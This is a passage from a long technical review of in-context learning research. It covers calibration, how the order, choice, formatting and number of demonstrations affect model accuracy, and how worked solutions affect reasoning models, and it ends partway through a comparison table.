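With one of their two-demonstration prompts, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive and 38.2 per cent of being negative. Suppose it rates a real review as 55 per cent positive and 45 per cent negative. The calibrated scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "positive" from 50 to 61.8 per cent.

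Calibration needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations, and it helped most where the model's accuracy was low. With four demonstrations, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent on AG News, a dataset of news topics, and that of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 59.1 to 79.9 per cent on SST-2. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, where the largest model already scored 95.6 per cent, it made almost no difference.

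Calibration does not remove order sensitivity. When Lu and colleagues calibrated GPT-2's predictions for every ordering of two demonstrations, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orderings. The empty query used for calibration may also not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both texts with "N/A" makes them identical, so the model leans towards "entailment" and the correction adds its own bias.

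Calibration can reduce the accuracy of newer models. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) applied it to Duplication Check, a true-or-false task built from meaningless strings. Accuracy fell from 69 to 60 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 73 to 60 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

### Reordering compared with replacing

Most research on prompts has focused on which demonstrations to use. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of that choice with the effect of the order. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and measured the accuracy of all 100 prompts on the same 500 test items. They did this for 15 models on seven datasets, which covered classifying texts by topic or place, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. The classification prompts had two demonstrations per class (8 to 28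 in all) and the mathematics prompts had eight.

An ordering has to mean the same thing for different sets if the comparison is to work. Li and colleagues therefore sorted every set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten shuffles to each sorted set. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i under shuffle j, then

order sensitivity = (1/10) Σᵢ std(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ₁₀)

selection sensitivity = (1/10) Σⱼ std(a₁ⱼ, …, a₁₀ⱼ)

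r = selection sensitivity / order sensitivity.

The first formula takes the standard deviation across orderings for each set and averages over the sets. The second takes the standard deviation across sets for each ordering and averages over the orderings. Suppose one set scores 80 and 84 per cent under two orderings and another scores 85 and 89. Changing the order moves accuracy by 4 points and changing the set moves it by 5, so r is 1.25.

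Average sensitivity was 0.0225 to the selection of demonstrations and 0.0197 to their order. In a 500-item test, replacing all the demonstrations typically changed about eleven answers, and reordering the same ones changed about ten.

| | Order sensitivity (points) | Selection sensitivity (points) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
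| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Gemma 3 27B, the largest open model in the study, had the highest ratio (r), and GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model, had the lowest. Both ratios depend heavily on a couple of datasets. Gemma's order sensitivity was under one point on five of the seven datasets and 5.3 points on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 nano's order sensitivity was 6.1 points on DBpedia and about one point on four other datasets. Order mattered less, relative to selection, for mathematics (r = 1.33 and 1.58 on two datasets) than for classification, where r averaged 1.09.

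The ratio may understate the role of order. The shuffles act on alphabetical positions, so changing the set also changes the content in each position, and the selection figure includes that effect. If no shuffle is good for every set, subtracting the variances gives a rough estimate of the variation due to the sets alone: √(0.0225² − 0.0197²) ≈ 0.011. By that estimate, sets differ by about one point in average accuracy, while orderings of the same set differ by about two.

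Some of those two points are due to chance, though, because an ordering can do well on one test just because it happens to suit a few borderline items. Only a test on new items can show whether an ordering is really better.

### Searching for a good ordering

Li and colleagues drew 128 random orderings of each set of demonstrations, scored them on up to 1,000 labelled development items, and measured the highest-scoring one on the 500 test items. In classification, it reached over 98 per cent of the accuracy of the ordering that proved best on the test items, and in tasks with written answers it reached over 95 per cent. Results stopped improving at about 250 development items.

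Those percentages overstate the gains, because an average ordering already scores close to the best. On news topics, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.5 per cent with an average ordering, 64.7 with the ordering the search chose and 66.5 with the best ordering in hindsight, so the search closed about half of the gap. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 65.8 to 66.9 per cent, against a best of 69.6. The largest gain was on DBpedia, where the same model went from 32.6 to 63.7 per cent. The gains on fresh items mean that part of the order effect is real. No search can be expected to match the best ordering in hindsight, because some of that ordering's lead comes from luck on those particular test items.

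For a bank with 20 demonstrations in its prompt, searching for a good order requires 250 labelled messages, more than the prompt itself did. Testing 128 orders on those messages takes 32,000 runs of the model.

Li and colleagues also tried the best ordering for GSM8K on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, and the best ordering for MATH on GSM8K. Averaged over nine models, MATH accuracy was 14.5 per cent with the borrowed ordering, 14.8 with random orderings and 18.8 with its own best. GSM8K accuracy was 40.0 per cent with either a borrowed or a random ordering and 43.9 with its own best. It is unsurprising that the borrowed orderings did no better than random ones, because they only rearranged examples by their position in an alphabetical list, such as "put the third example first". A rule about content, such as putting the hardest example last, might still transfer.

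### Larger models

Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, and no one appears to have published measurements of how demonstration order affects full-size frontier models from 2026. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, published in November, does not cover order.

The closest evidence is about other parts of the prompt. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested 18 models that take both text and images by reordering answer options, retrieved documents, pieces of evidence and images. More capable models changed their answers less often (rank correlation about −0.95). The best models from three frontier families changed 17 per cent of their answers on average, compared with 36 per cent for the best from four open-weight families. The most capable model still changed 13.4 per cent. If the same holds for demonstrations, the strongest models should be less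 sensitive to demonstration order than the models Li and colleagues tested, but still sensitive to it.

Order can matter little in smaller models too. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) shuffled eight well-chosen image demonstrations and got nearly identical results. In the text classification experiments of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation across orderings was about 11 per cent of the mean loss. Liu and colleagues had also concluded that order made little difference once they had retrieved the nearest examples for each query. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that adding demonstrations reduces the effect of order in classification but increases it when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning.

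### Choosing an order without labels

Lu and colleagues wanted to find a good ordering without a labelled development set. They had the model continue each of the 24 prompts to produce made-up reviews, and pooled these without the labels the model had given them. Then they had the model classify the whole pool under each ordering and calculated the entropy of the label shares, the same measure that Qian and colleagues' APE tool applies to repeated runs. The entropy is 0.20 when 95 per cent of the reviews are classified as positive and 0.69 when the labels are split evenly. Lu and colleagues kept the four orderings with the highest entropy.

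Across eleven datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 13 per cent of its original value. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 74.5 to 84.8 per cent for the GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion weights, but stayed at 93.9 per cent for the largest GPT-3 model, which had little sensitivity to order on that dataset.

High entropy is a good sign only if the labels are about equally common. A bank that gets mostly questions about card delivery would want an uneven split. *In context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* proposes two other tests. If the bank knows roughly how common each intent is, it can run the candidate orderings on unlabelled messages and pick the one whose predicted label shares are closest to those proportions. If it doesn't, it can pick the ordering that gives the most even label probabilities for an empty query. This test uses Zhao and colleagues' measurement to choose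 an ordering instead of correcting one.

### Learning a distribution over orderings

Random search treats every ordering as a separate candidate. It learns nothing general from a good one, such as that a particular demonstration works best near the start. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, use a Plackett–Luce distribution, which gives each demonstration i a score θᵢ and fills the positions one at a time. The probability that a demonstration comes next is

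exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations not yet placed. If three demonstrations have scores of 1, 0 and 0, the first one leads with probability 0.58, and each of the two orderings that start with it has probability 0.29. With equal scores, all six orderings would have probability 0.17.

The method works as follows:

1. Set every score to zero, so that all orderings are equally likely.
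2. Draw a batch of orderings from the distribution.
3. Measure the accuracy of each on labelled items and keep the best fifth.
4. Adjust the scores to make those orderings more likely, and repeat from step 2.
5. Draw a few orderings from the final distribution and keep the one that does best on separate labelled items.

A single set of scores cannot express a rule such as "if A comes first, B should come second", so one version mixes four distributions, each with its own scores.

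Batorski and Swoboda compared this version with other methods on five classification datasets. The random search had the same number of candidate orderings as PLR.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B, 4 demonstrations | Qwen 2.5 7B, 16 | Llama 3.1 8B, 4 | Llama 3.1 8B, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 71.2 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Highest entropy (no labels) | 71.2 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
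| Known label proportions | 72.3 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 76.3 |
| Random search | 73.6 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| PLR, four distributions | 74.1 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

Lu and colleagues' entropy method, which had worked well on GPT-2, gave no gain for Qwen and little for Llama. Matching known label proportions, which needs no labelled development items, did almost as well as random search in three of the four columns and slightly better in the other. For Llama, random search achieved about two-thirds of PLR's gain with 16 demonstrations and most of it with four, which have only 24 possible orderings.

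PLR's gains also came disproportionately from one dataset. With 16 demonstrations, Llama's score rose from 84.1 to 93.2 per cent on Subj, but only from 92.1 to 92.8 on film reviews. Unlike the two label-based methods, PLR can handle tasks without a fixed list of labels. On GSM8K with four demonstrations, it raised Qwen's score from 35.5 to 40.9 per cent, while random search reached 36.1. PLR still needs labelled items for every new task, and Batorski and Swoboda tested it only on models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

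### Averaging and order-independent processing

A bank can also average out the effect of order instead of choosing one ordering. It runs each query under several orderings, averages the probability of each label, and picks the label with the highest average. If the model gives card_arrival a probability of 0.70 under one ordering and 0.40 under the reverse, the average is 0.55. Averaging over every ordering would make the answer independent of order, but even eight demonstrations have 40,320 orderings. Rotating the list so that each demonstration appears once in every position takes only eight runs per query.

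Averaging predictions over several orderings needs no labels, but it multiplies the computation for every query, whereas a search for a good ordering runs only once. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all orderings share, such as GPT-3's preference for common words.

Another approach gives each demonstration its own prompt and runs the prompts in parallel. A second paper titled *Order Matters* (2024), on models that take images, credits this approach to Zhang and colleagues. Summing or averaging the results then makes order irrelevant. However, the model never sees two demonstrations together, so it cannot compare a card_arrival message with a card_delivery_estimate one. Performance would probably suffer most with arbitrary labels, because the lookup that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B depends on labels that repeat within the prompt.

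Evidence for this approach is hard to interpret. Saglam and Kalogerias found that a method called DEmO raised Gemma 2 2B from 7 to 85 per cent on a format-recognition task but made no difference to Qwen3-4B. They attribute the gain to processing each demonstration independently. Batorski and Swoboda say DEmO picks an ordering for each query, so the gain may have come from a better order.

Order independence can also be built into the network. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) proves that its architecture gives the same output for any order of demonstrations, but this approach requires training a new model.

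Asking the model to ignore order is less reliable. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested three models on naming the most common label among 2,000 items in various orders, using prompts with a reminder to count every item or a suggested strategy. The best of these changes improved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's overall accuracy, but not its accuracy for every order, and another made all three models less accurate.

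### Formatting

The layout of a prompt can matter as much as the order of its demonstrations. A bank might write "Message:" and "Intent:" on separate lines, put both on one line with a dash between them, or use capital letters. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that tests a sample of plausible formats for a task and reports the range of accuracy. The range stayed wide even with larger models, more demonstrations or instruction tuning. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), accuracy in that study varied by up to 76 points for some models.

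More recently, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, varied the character that separates one demonstration from the next, testing commas, new lines, semicolons and others with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, varied by as much as 23 per cent in either direction, and larger models varied no less. Changing the separator alone could put any of the models at the top of the ranking. Telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect made the results more stable.

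Frontier models are steadier, at least on questions that are easy for them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no special prompt, an instruction to act as an expert, and a fixed answer format. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across the conditions. Claude scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8 per cent, which left little room for a better prompt to help. The conditions varied the instructions but not the layout of demonstrations.

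The 2023 study found that a format's performance on one model correlates only weakly with its performance on another. Lu and colleagues found the same for orderings. A bank that switches models should therefore retest the format and the ordering on labelled messages that it did not use to write the prompt.

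## How many demonstrations help, and when worked solutions do

GPT-3's context window held at most about 100 demonstrations. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of two million tokens, enough for the entire training set of many tasks, so researchers could test whether thousands of demonstrations work better than a handful. The results depend on what the demonstrations contain. A Banking77 message labeled with its intent takes about 27 tokens. A worked solution to a geometry problem, which gives a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning steps) before the answer, is about 30 times as long, and its steps may not suit the next problem.

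### Thousands of labelled examples

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and found large gains over few-shot prompts on a wide range of tasks. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested smaller models on five classification datasets, including Banking77, and restricted the models' answers to valid labels. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window, going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

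The table gives the best score that three versions of Llama 2 reached on 250 Banking77 messages.

| Accuracy (%) | 4,000-token window | 32,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 56.4 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Chosen for each query by BM25 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 94.0 |

Retrieved demonstrations in the smallest context window beat randomly chosen ones in the largest. Retrieval's lead over random choice shrank as prompts grew, from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500. A fixed random set may be worth losing the last 4.9 points, because the model can process it once and reuse the result for every query.

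The order of demonstrations also mattered less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But when Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label, Llama 2's accuracy on a dataset with 151 labels fell by 25.7 points.

Larger models gain less from careful selection of demonstrations. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared random choice with demonstrations picked for similarity to the query, variety or difficulty, and with a set arranged from easiest to hardest. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets, with 64 demonstrations per prompt. The alternatives were significantly better than random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons, and chance alone would produce several of those. On Banking77, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored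 87.8 per cent with random demonstrations and 88.6 per cent with the best alternative.

A prompt can also be too long. Baek and colleagues kept doubling the number of demonstrations, repeating the same ones when a dataset ran out. Accuracy generally began to fall once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the context window. Repeated examples add length without adding errors, so the length itself seems to lower accuracy.

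### Where accuracy levels off

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested when more demonstrations stop helping on Banking77. They gave Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 70 messages per intent, or 77 to 5,390 in all. Accuracy levelled off at 50 to 70 messages per intent. With randomly chosen messages, it was 80.8 per cent at 50 per intent (3,850 in all) and 82.3 per cent at 70, a gain of 1.5 points from 1,540 more messages. Putting the same messages in ten random orders changed accuracy by more than that, 2 to 3 per cent. The experiment could not go further, because 5,390 messages fill the model's 128,000-token window.

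Llama 3.3 70B did better than the 8B model with short and medium-length prompts, but with the longest ones its accuracy dropped and the smaller model caught up.

Messages similar to the query worked best in small prompts, and random ones in large prompts. The best result came from retrieving the 77 messages most similar to each query, about a seventieth as many as the largest prompt held. When Upasani and colleagues took the most similar messages from every intent, accuracy fell from 83.4 per cent with one message per intent to 67.4 per cent with 70.

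That fall is hard to reconcile with Bertsch and colleagues' results, in which retrieval kept its lead on Banking77 throughout. The nearest 5,390 messages are more than half of the dataset's training messages, so a random set of that size would share over half of them. The choice of messages therefore seems unlikely to explain a 15-point gap between similar and random selection. If the retrieved prompts listed the messages intent by intent, they had the grouping that lowered Llama 2's score by 25.7 points, which may account for much of the gap.

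There are several explanations for the levelling off. Gao and Gao found that, in a reader head, extra matching labels only divided a nearly fixed share of attention. Bertsch and colleagues found more evidence that a long prompt works as a lookup table. Accuracy hardly changed when they let each demonstration attend only to nearby ones, while the query could still attend to all of them, so the demonstrations apparently do not need to be compared with one another. If so, adding demonstrations makes a close match to the query more likely, but each new one is less likely to be closer than the best match already in the prompt.

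Baek and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why random choice is enough. They turned the examples into vectors and measured the volume each set spanned. However they chose the examples, a set of 64 already spanned over 80 per cent of the full dataset's volume on nearly all tasks.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, found that a few demonstrations provide most of the benefit. They ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on reasoning tasks with many random subsets of the available examples, then fitted a statistical model to the scores to estimate how much each example helped. On one task, the 20 best examples did almost as well as all 42. On another, which asks the model to name shapes, the ten best did at least as well as the 30 worst. Adding randomly chosen examples to a prompt improves results partly because the prompt becomes more likely to include the useful ones.

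This is compatible with the results of Baek and colleagues, who chose examples by similarity, diversity or difficulty, whereas Wan and colleagues chose them by their measured effect on accuracy, which takes labelled validation items and many runs of the model. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Pfister and colleagues, 2025) offers a cheaper compromise, combining a few demonstrations retrieved for each query with a much larger fixed set that the model processes only once. With Gemini models, this consistently beat random selection and matched or beat the best selection method for as little as a tenth of the cost.

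### Demonstrations written by the model

Thousands of demonstrations need thousands of answers, and worked solutions take far longer to write than labels, so Agarwal and colleagues had the model write the solutions. In their method, reinforced in-context learning, the model attempts each training problem, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the known final answer. People still have to supply the final answers, but not the reasoning.

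They also tried filling the prompt with unsolved problems. This worked well in many-shot prompts too, particularly on difficult reasoning tasks. In classification, however, Min and colleagues had found that prompts listing only inputs did no better than prompts without demonstrations. A likely reason for the difference is that a model that can already solve a type of problem only needs the prompt to identify the type. A list of unlabelled bank messages would not show how a particular bank separates card_arrival from card_delivery_estimate.

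Baek and colleagues went further and had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate both the inputs and the answers. For each task, they generated 3,000 examples from real ones, had the model rate their quality, and added the higher-rated half to the real examples. The model's average score rose from 0.574 to 0.601. Accuracy on Banking77 rose from 87.8 to 88.9 per cent.

The invented examples could not replace the real ones. On reasoning tasks, Gemini scored 65.0 per cent with the real examples alone, 61.1 with the invented ones alone and 69.6 with both. Without the quality filter, it scored 66.6 with both. When Baek and colleagues swapped the answers of some demonstrations at random, accuracy held up fairly well until about a quarter of them were wrong, then fell noticeably, most of all in translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe.

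Rewriting worked solutions can improve them. Wan and colleagues put the most helpful demonstrations in a prompt and had the model solve the remaining training problems again. Prompts built from the new solutions beat prompts of the same size built from the old ones.

### Worked solutions and the answer format

Few-shot prompts with worked solutions were the standard way to test models on mathematics for years. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that much of the prompts' apparent benefit came from a scoring error.

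Common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in the model's output as its answer, but the prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. If the model boxes the right answer, 18, and then adds that the bill was for 3 people, the program reads 3 and marks the answer wrong. Demonstrations that end with a sentence like "So the answer is 18" lead the model to finish the same way, so the last number is its final answer.

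When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring program to read the number in the box, zero-shot accuracy rose above every few-shot score. The comparison was uneven because they corrected the scoring only for the zero-shot outputs, but they applied the correction to every condition in the later experiments.

The masking tests show which part of a demonstration had been helping under the old scoring. Cheng and colleagues first replaced the question in each demonstration with "xxx", then both the question and the reasoning, leaving the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each step. Demonstrations with only the closing phrase left were still better than none, while fully masked ones did no better than a zero-shot prompt. Since the closing-phrase demonstrations contained no problem or solution, they could only have helped by teaching the model how to end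 its answer.

With the scoring corrected, they tested seven ways of choosing eight worked solutions, including random choice, similarity and a fast version of vote-k. They ran Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models with up to 72 billion parameters on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. In most cases the few-shot scores were no higher than the zero-shot score. Using fewer demonstrations did not change this, and the occasional gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 per cent.

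Demonstrations written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, usually worked slightly better than the standard ones. With six of these demonstrations, Qwen2.5-72B did better on MATH than it did zero-shot. But replacing half the words with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, lowered accuracy only a little in most settings.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, but their error counts suggest a weaker conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B missed 183 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 problems both times. The demonstrations changed many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better. Any change to the prompt would probably have caused some of these differences.

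The weakest and oldest models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, did improve substantially when given worked solutions, even with corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more add nothing. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of the number of demonstrations, similarly reports that proprietary models gained less from demonstrations than open ones.

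Upasani and colleagues used the usual scoring, but their results for Llama 3.3 70B still fit the format explanation. They tested the model on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), GSM8K, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) and reading comprehension with calculation (DROP). Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on DROP, where they measure overlap with the right answer.

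| Score | No demonstrations | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| SWDE | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| DROP | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |

A model of this size knows school science, so a 55-point jump after four demonstrations almost certainly comes from answering in the expected form. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the next 28 demonstrations added nothing. On GPQA, where the format was less of an obstacle, accuracy rose slightly at first, but most of that gain disappeared as the prompt grew. Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern on GPQA when the demonstrations contained chains of thought, with accuracy peaking at four and then declining.

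### Worked solutions for reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek avoided demonstrations when it tested its R1 model because they might lower the scores, and OpenAI's guidance for its reasoning models advises against prompting for a chain of thought. Demonstrations may hurt these models because they are usually short and simple compared with the reasoning the models write themselves.

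Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with much better demonstrations in *From Harm to Help*. For each test problem, they retrieved similar problems from a collection of 114,000 worked examples with complete reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The test problems came from GPQA and the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

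Every model did worse with demonstrations than without. On the AIME, one worked solution lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one lowered it by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. Even the two models trained on R1's reasoning lost accuracy, although the demonstrations were in exactly the style they had learned.

Wang and colleagues identify two causes from individual cases. One is that the model sometimes fails to carry over a useful method. In one AIME problem, eight people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has occupied chairs on both sides. The demonstration handled a rule against certain neighbouring pairs by listing the forbidden patterns. The same method would have worked for the chairs, where the forbidden pattern is three occupied seats in a row, but the model assumed that no two people could sit next to each other.

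The other cause is that the model copies steps from a problem that only looks similar, but Wang and colleagues' example of this is less convincing. The AIME problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. After reading a demonstration about splitting the same digits into two groups with sums near 18, the model decided that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a copied mistake. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits from 1 to 8 add up to at least 10. The model may have reached its conclusion without justifying it.

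A simple fix was to let the model reason with the demonstration in view and then remove the demonstration before it wrote the answer. This recovered some of the lost accuracy but still left it below the zero-shot score. Their full remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the worked solution away from the final reasoning as well:

1. The model compares the new problem with the demonstration's problem and lists what they share and where they differ.
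2. It reads the demonstration's solution together with this comparison and writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem using only the problem and those notes.

A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests changes to its reasoning, reviews them and revises. Extra computation can raise accuracy without any demonstrations, so Wang and colleagues also had the models solve each problem 3 or 32 times and take the most common answer.

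| AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | One attempt | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B trained on R1 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 14B trained on R1 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

I2S beat the vote of three, which makes a similar number of passes over the problem. The vote of 32 beat I2S+, so on these problems demonstrations plus refinement did no better than repeated attempts without demonstrations. On GPQA, I2S+ beat the vote of 32 for two of the three models. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of six points means about two more solved. I2S also raised the score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34 to 48 per cent on the AIME.

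### Up to 128 worked solutions

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues found a more favourable result with many more demonstrations. They gave models 16 to 128 worked solutions to geometry and number theory problems from MATH, and to questions about detective novels. Adding solutions had erratic effects on ordinary models and often made them worse, and even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes lost accuracy. Reasoning models improved, including QwQ (32 billion weights) and DeepSeek-R1 (685 billion).

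Their detailed scores for two reasoning models are less uniform than that summary. These prompts list the demonstrations in their original order.

| Accuracy (%) | 16 solutions | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective novels | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
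| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective novels | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

On geometry, Qwen3-14B's whole gain came with the last doubling, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing. On the detective novels, GPT-5.2 improved steadily while Qwen3-14B got worse. The detective-novel scores are multiples of 1/154, so there were probably 154 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about three percentage points.

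Chung and colleagues tested whether the extra solutions taught the models how to solve the problems. They kept every problem and final answer but replaced all the solutions with copies of the first one. With 16 demonstrations, this did not lower scores. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.1 to 70.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0 to 65.8. They take these drops as evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations. But even with the copied solutions, the 8B model rose from 57.6 to 65.8 per cent as the number of demonstrations grew, a gain of 8.2 points compared with 9.4 with the correct solutions. Most of that model's improvement therefore came from the problems, the final answers and the length of the prompt.

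Chung and colleagues ranked the training problems by how closely they resembled each query and built prompts from the most and the least similar ones. On Banking77, similar demonstrations consistently worked better. On geometry, number theory and the detective novels, they did worse than either dissimilar demonstrations or the original selection, averaged over five models. In one case, the query asked for a length in a right-angled triangle divided by a perpendicular line. The retrieved problem also asked for a length and had right-angled triangles, but its solution used the fixed 1:2 ratio in a triangle with a 60-degree angle, which does not apply to the query. Retrieval by wording misled a model in the same way on Gabouj and colleagues' sandwich problem.

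Models also did better with solutions they had written themselves. Qwen3-14B scored 94.4 per cent on number theory with 128 of its own solutions, compared with 91.2 with the dataset's. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6 per cent on geometry with 16 of its own solutions, all of which ended in wrong answers, and 23.6 with 16 correct ones from the dataset. Solutions from a stronger model were not reliably better than a model's own. Qwen3-8B did better with 16 or 32 of Qwen3-14B's solutions than with its own, but with 128 it scored 81.2 per cent, against 88.5 with its own. Chung and colleagues argue that a demonstration helps only if the model can follow it, and that a model follows its own way of writing most easily.

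### Ordering solutions by curvature

The order of worked solutions matters more as their number grows, unlike with labelled messages. Chung and colleagues measured this by testing each set of demonstrations in five random orders. When they repeated the test on new sets, accuracy varied more with the longest prompts than with the shortest for three of four models.

Their explanation is that a model learns from a sequence of solutions somewhat as a student learns from a textbook, and abrupt changes of subject get in the way. To measure abruptness, they turn each demonstration into a vector eᵢ and treat an ordering as a path from point to point. The turn at each demonstration is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it:

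θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)·(eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖) ].

The curvature of an ordering is the sum of the angles turned along its path. If three demonstrations lie on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2, visiting them in that order gives a curvature of 0, while the order 0, 2, 1 doubles back and gives 180 degrees. Across random orderings of 128 mathematics solutions, lower curvature tended to go with higher accuracy (correlation −0.55).

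Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS) looks for a smooth ordering of demonstrations, much as a salesman plans a short route through many towns. It scores each step between two demonstrations by adding the distance between them to an estimate of how sharply the path would have to turn next. A standard search finds a round trip with a low total score, and CDS cuts it at the longest step. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest result. This takes under a minute on an ordinary processor and needs no labelled development set.

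The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 solutions, where accuracy rose from 75.4 to 80.8 per cent. Across the 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four prompt sizes, CDS beat the original order 18 times and lost five times, with an average gain of 1.6 points. With 128 solutions, it changed the mathematics scores by less than a point. Chung and colleagues also tested orderings that kept neighbouring demonstrations close together but made the path turn as sharply as possible. These did worse than CDS in all 16 comparisons, partly because the sharp turns themselves lowered accuracy. For GPT-5.2, these orderings sometimes also scored below the original order.

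### Whether the studies conflict

Wang and colleagues found that worked solutions harm reasoning models, which seems to conflict with Chung and colleagues' finding that these models gain from them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, add a comparison with current small models, using three correct solutions that each model had written itself.

| | Models | Solutions in the prompt | Compared with | Change in accuracy |
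|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Ordinary models, up to 72B | 2 to 8 | No demonstrations | Little or none |
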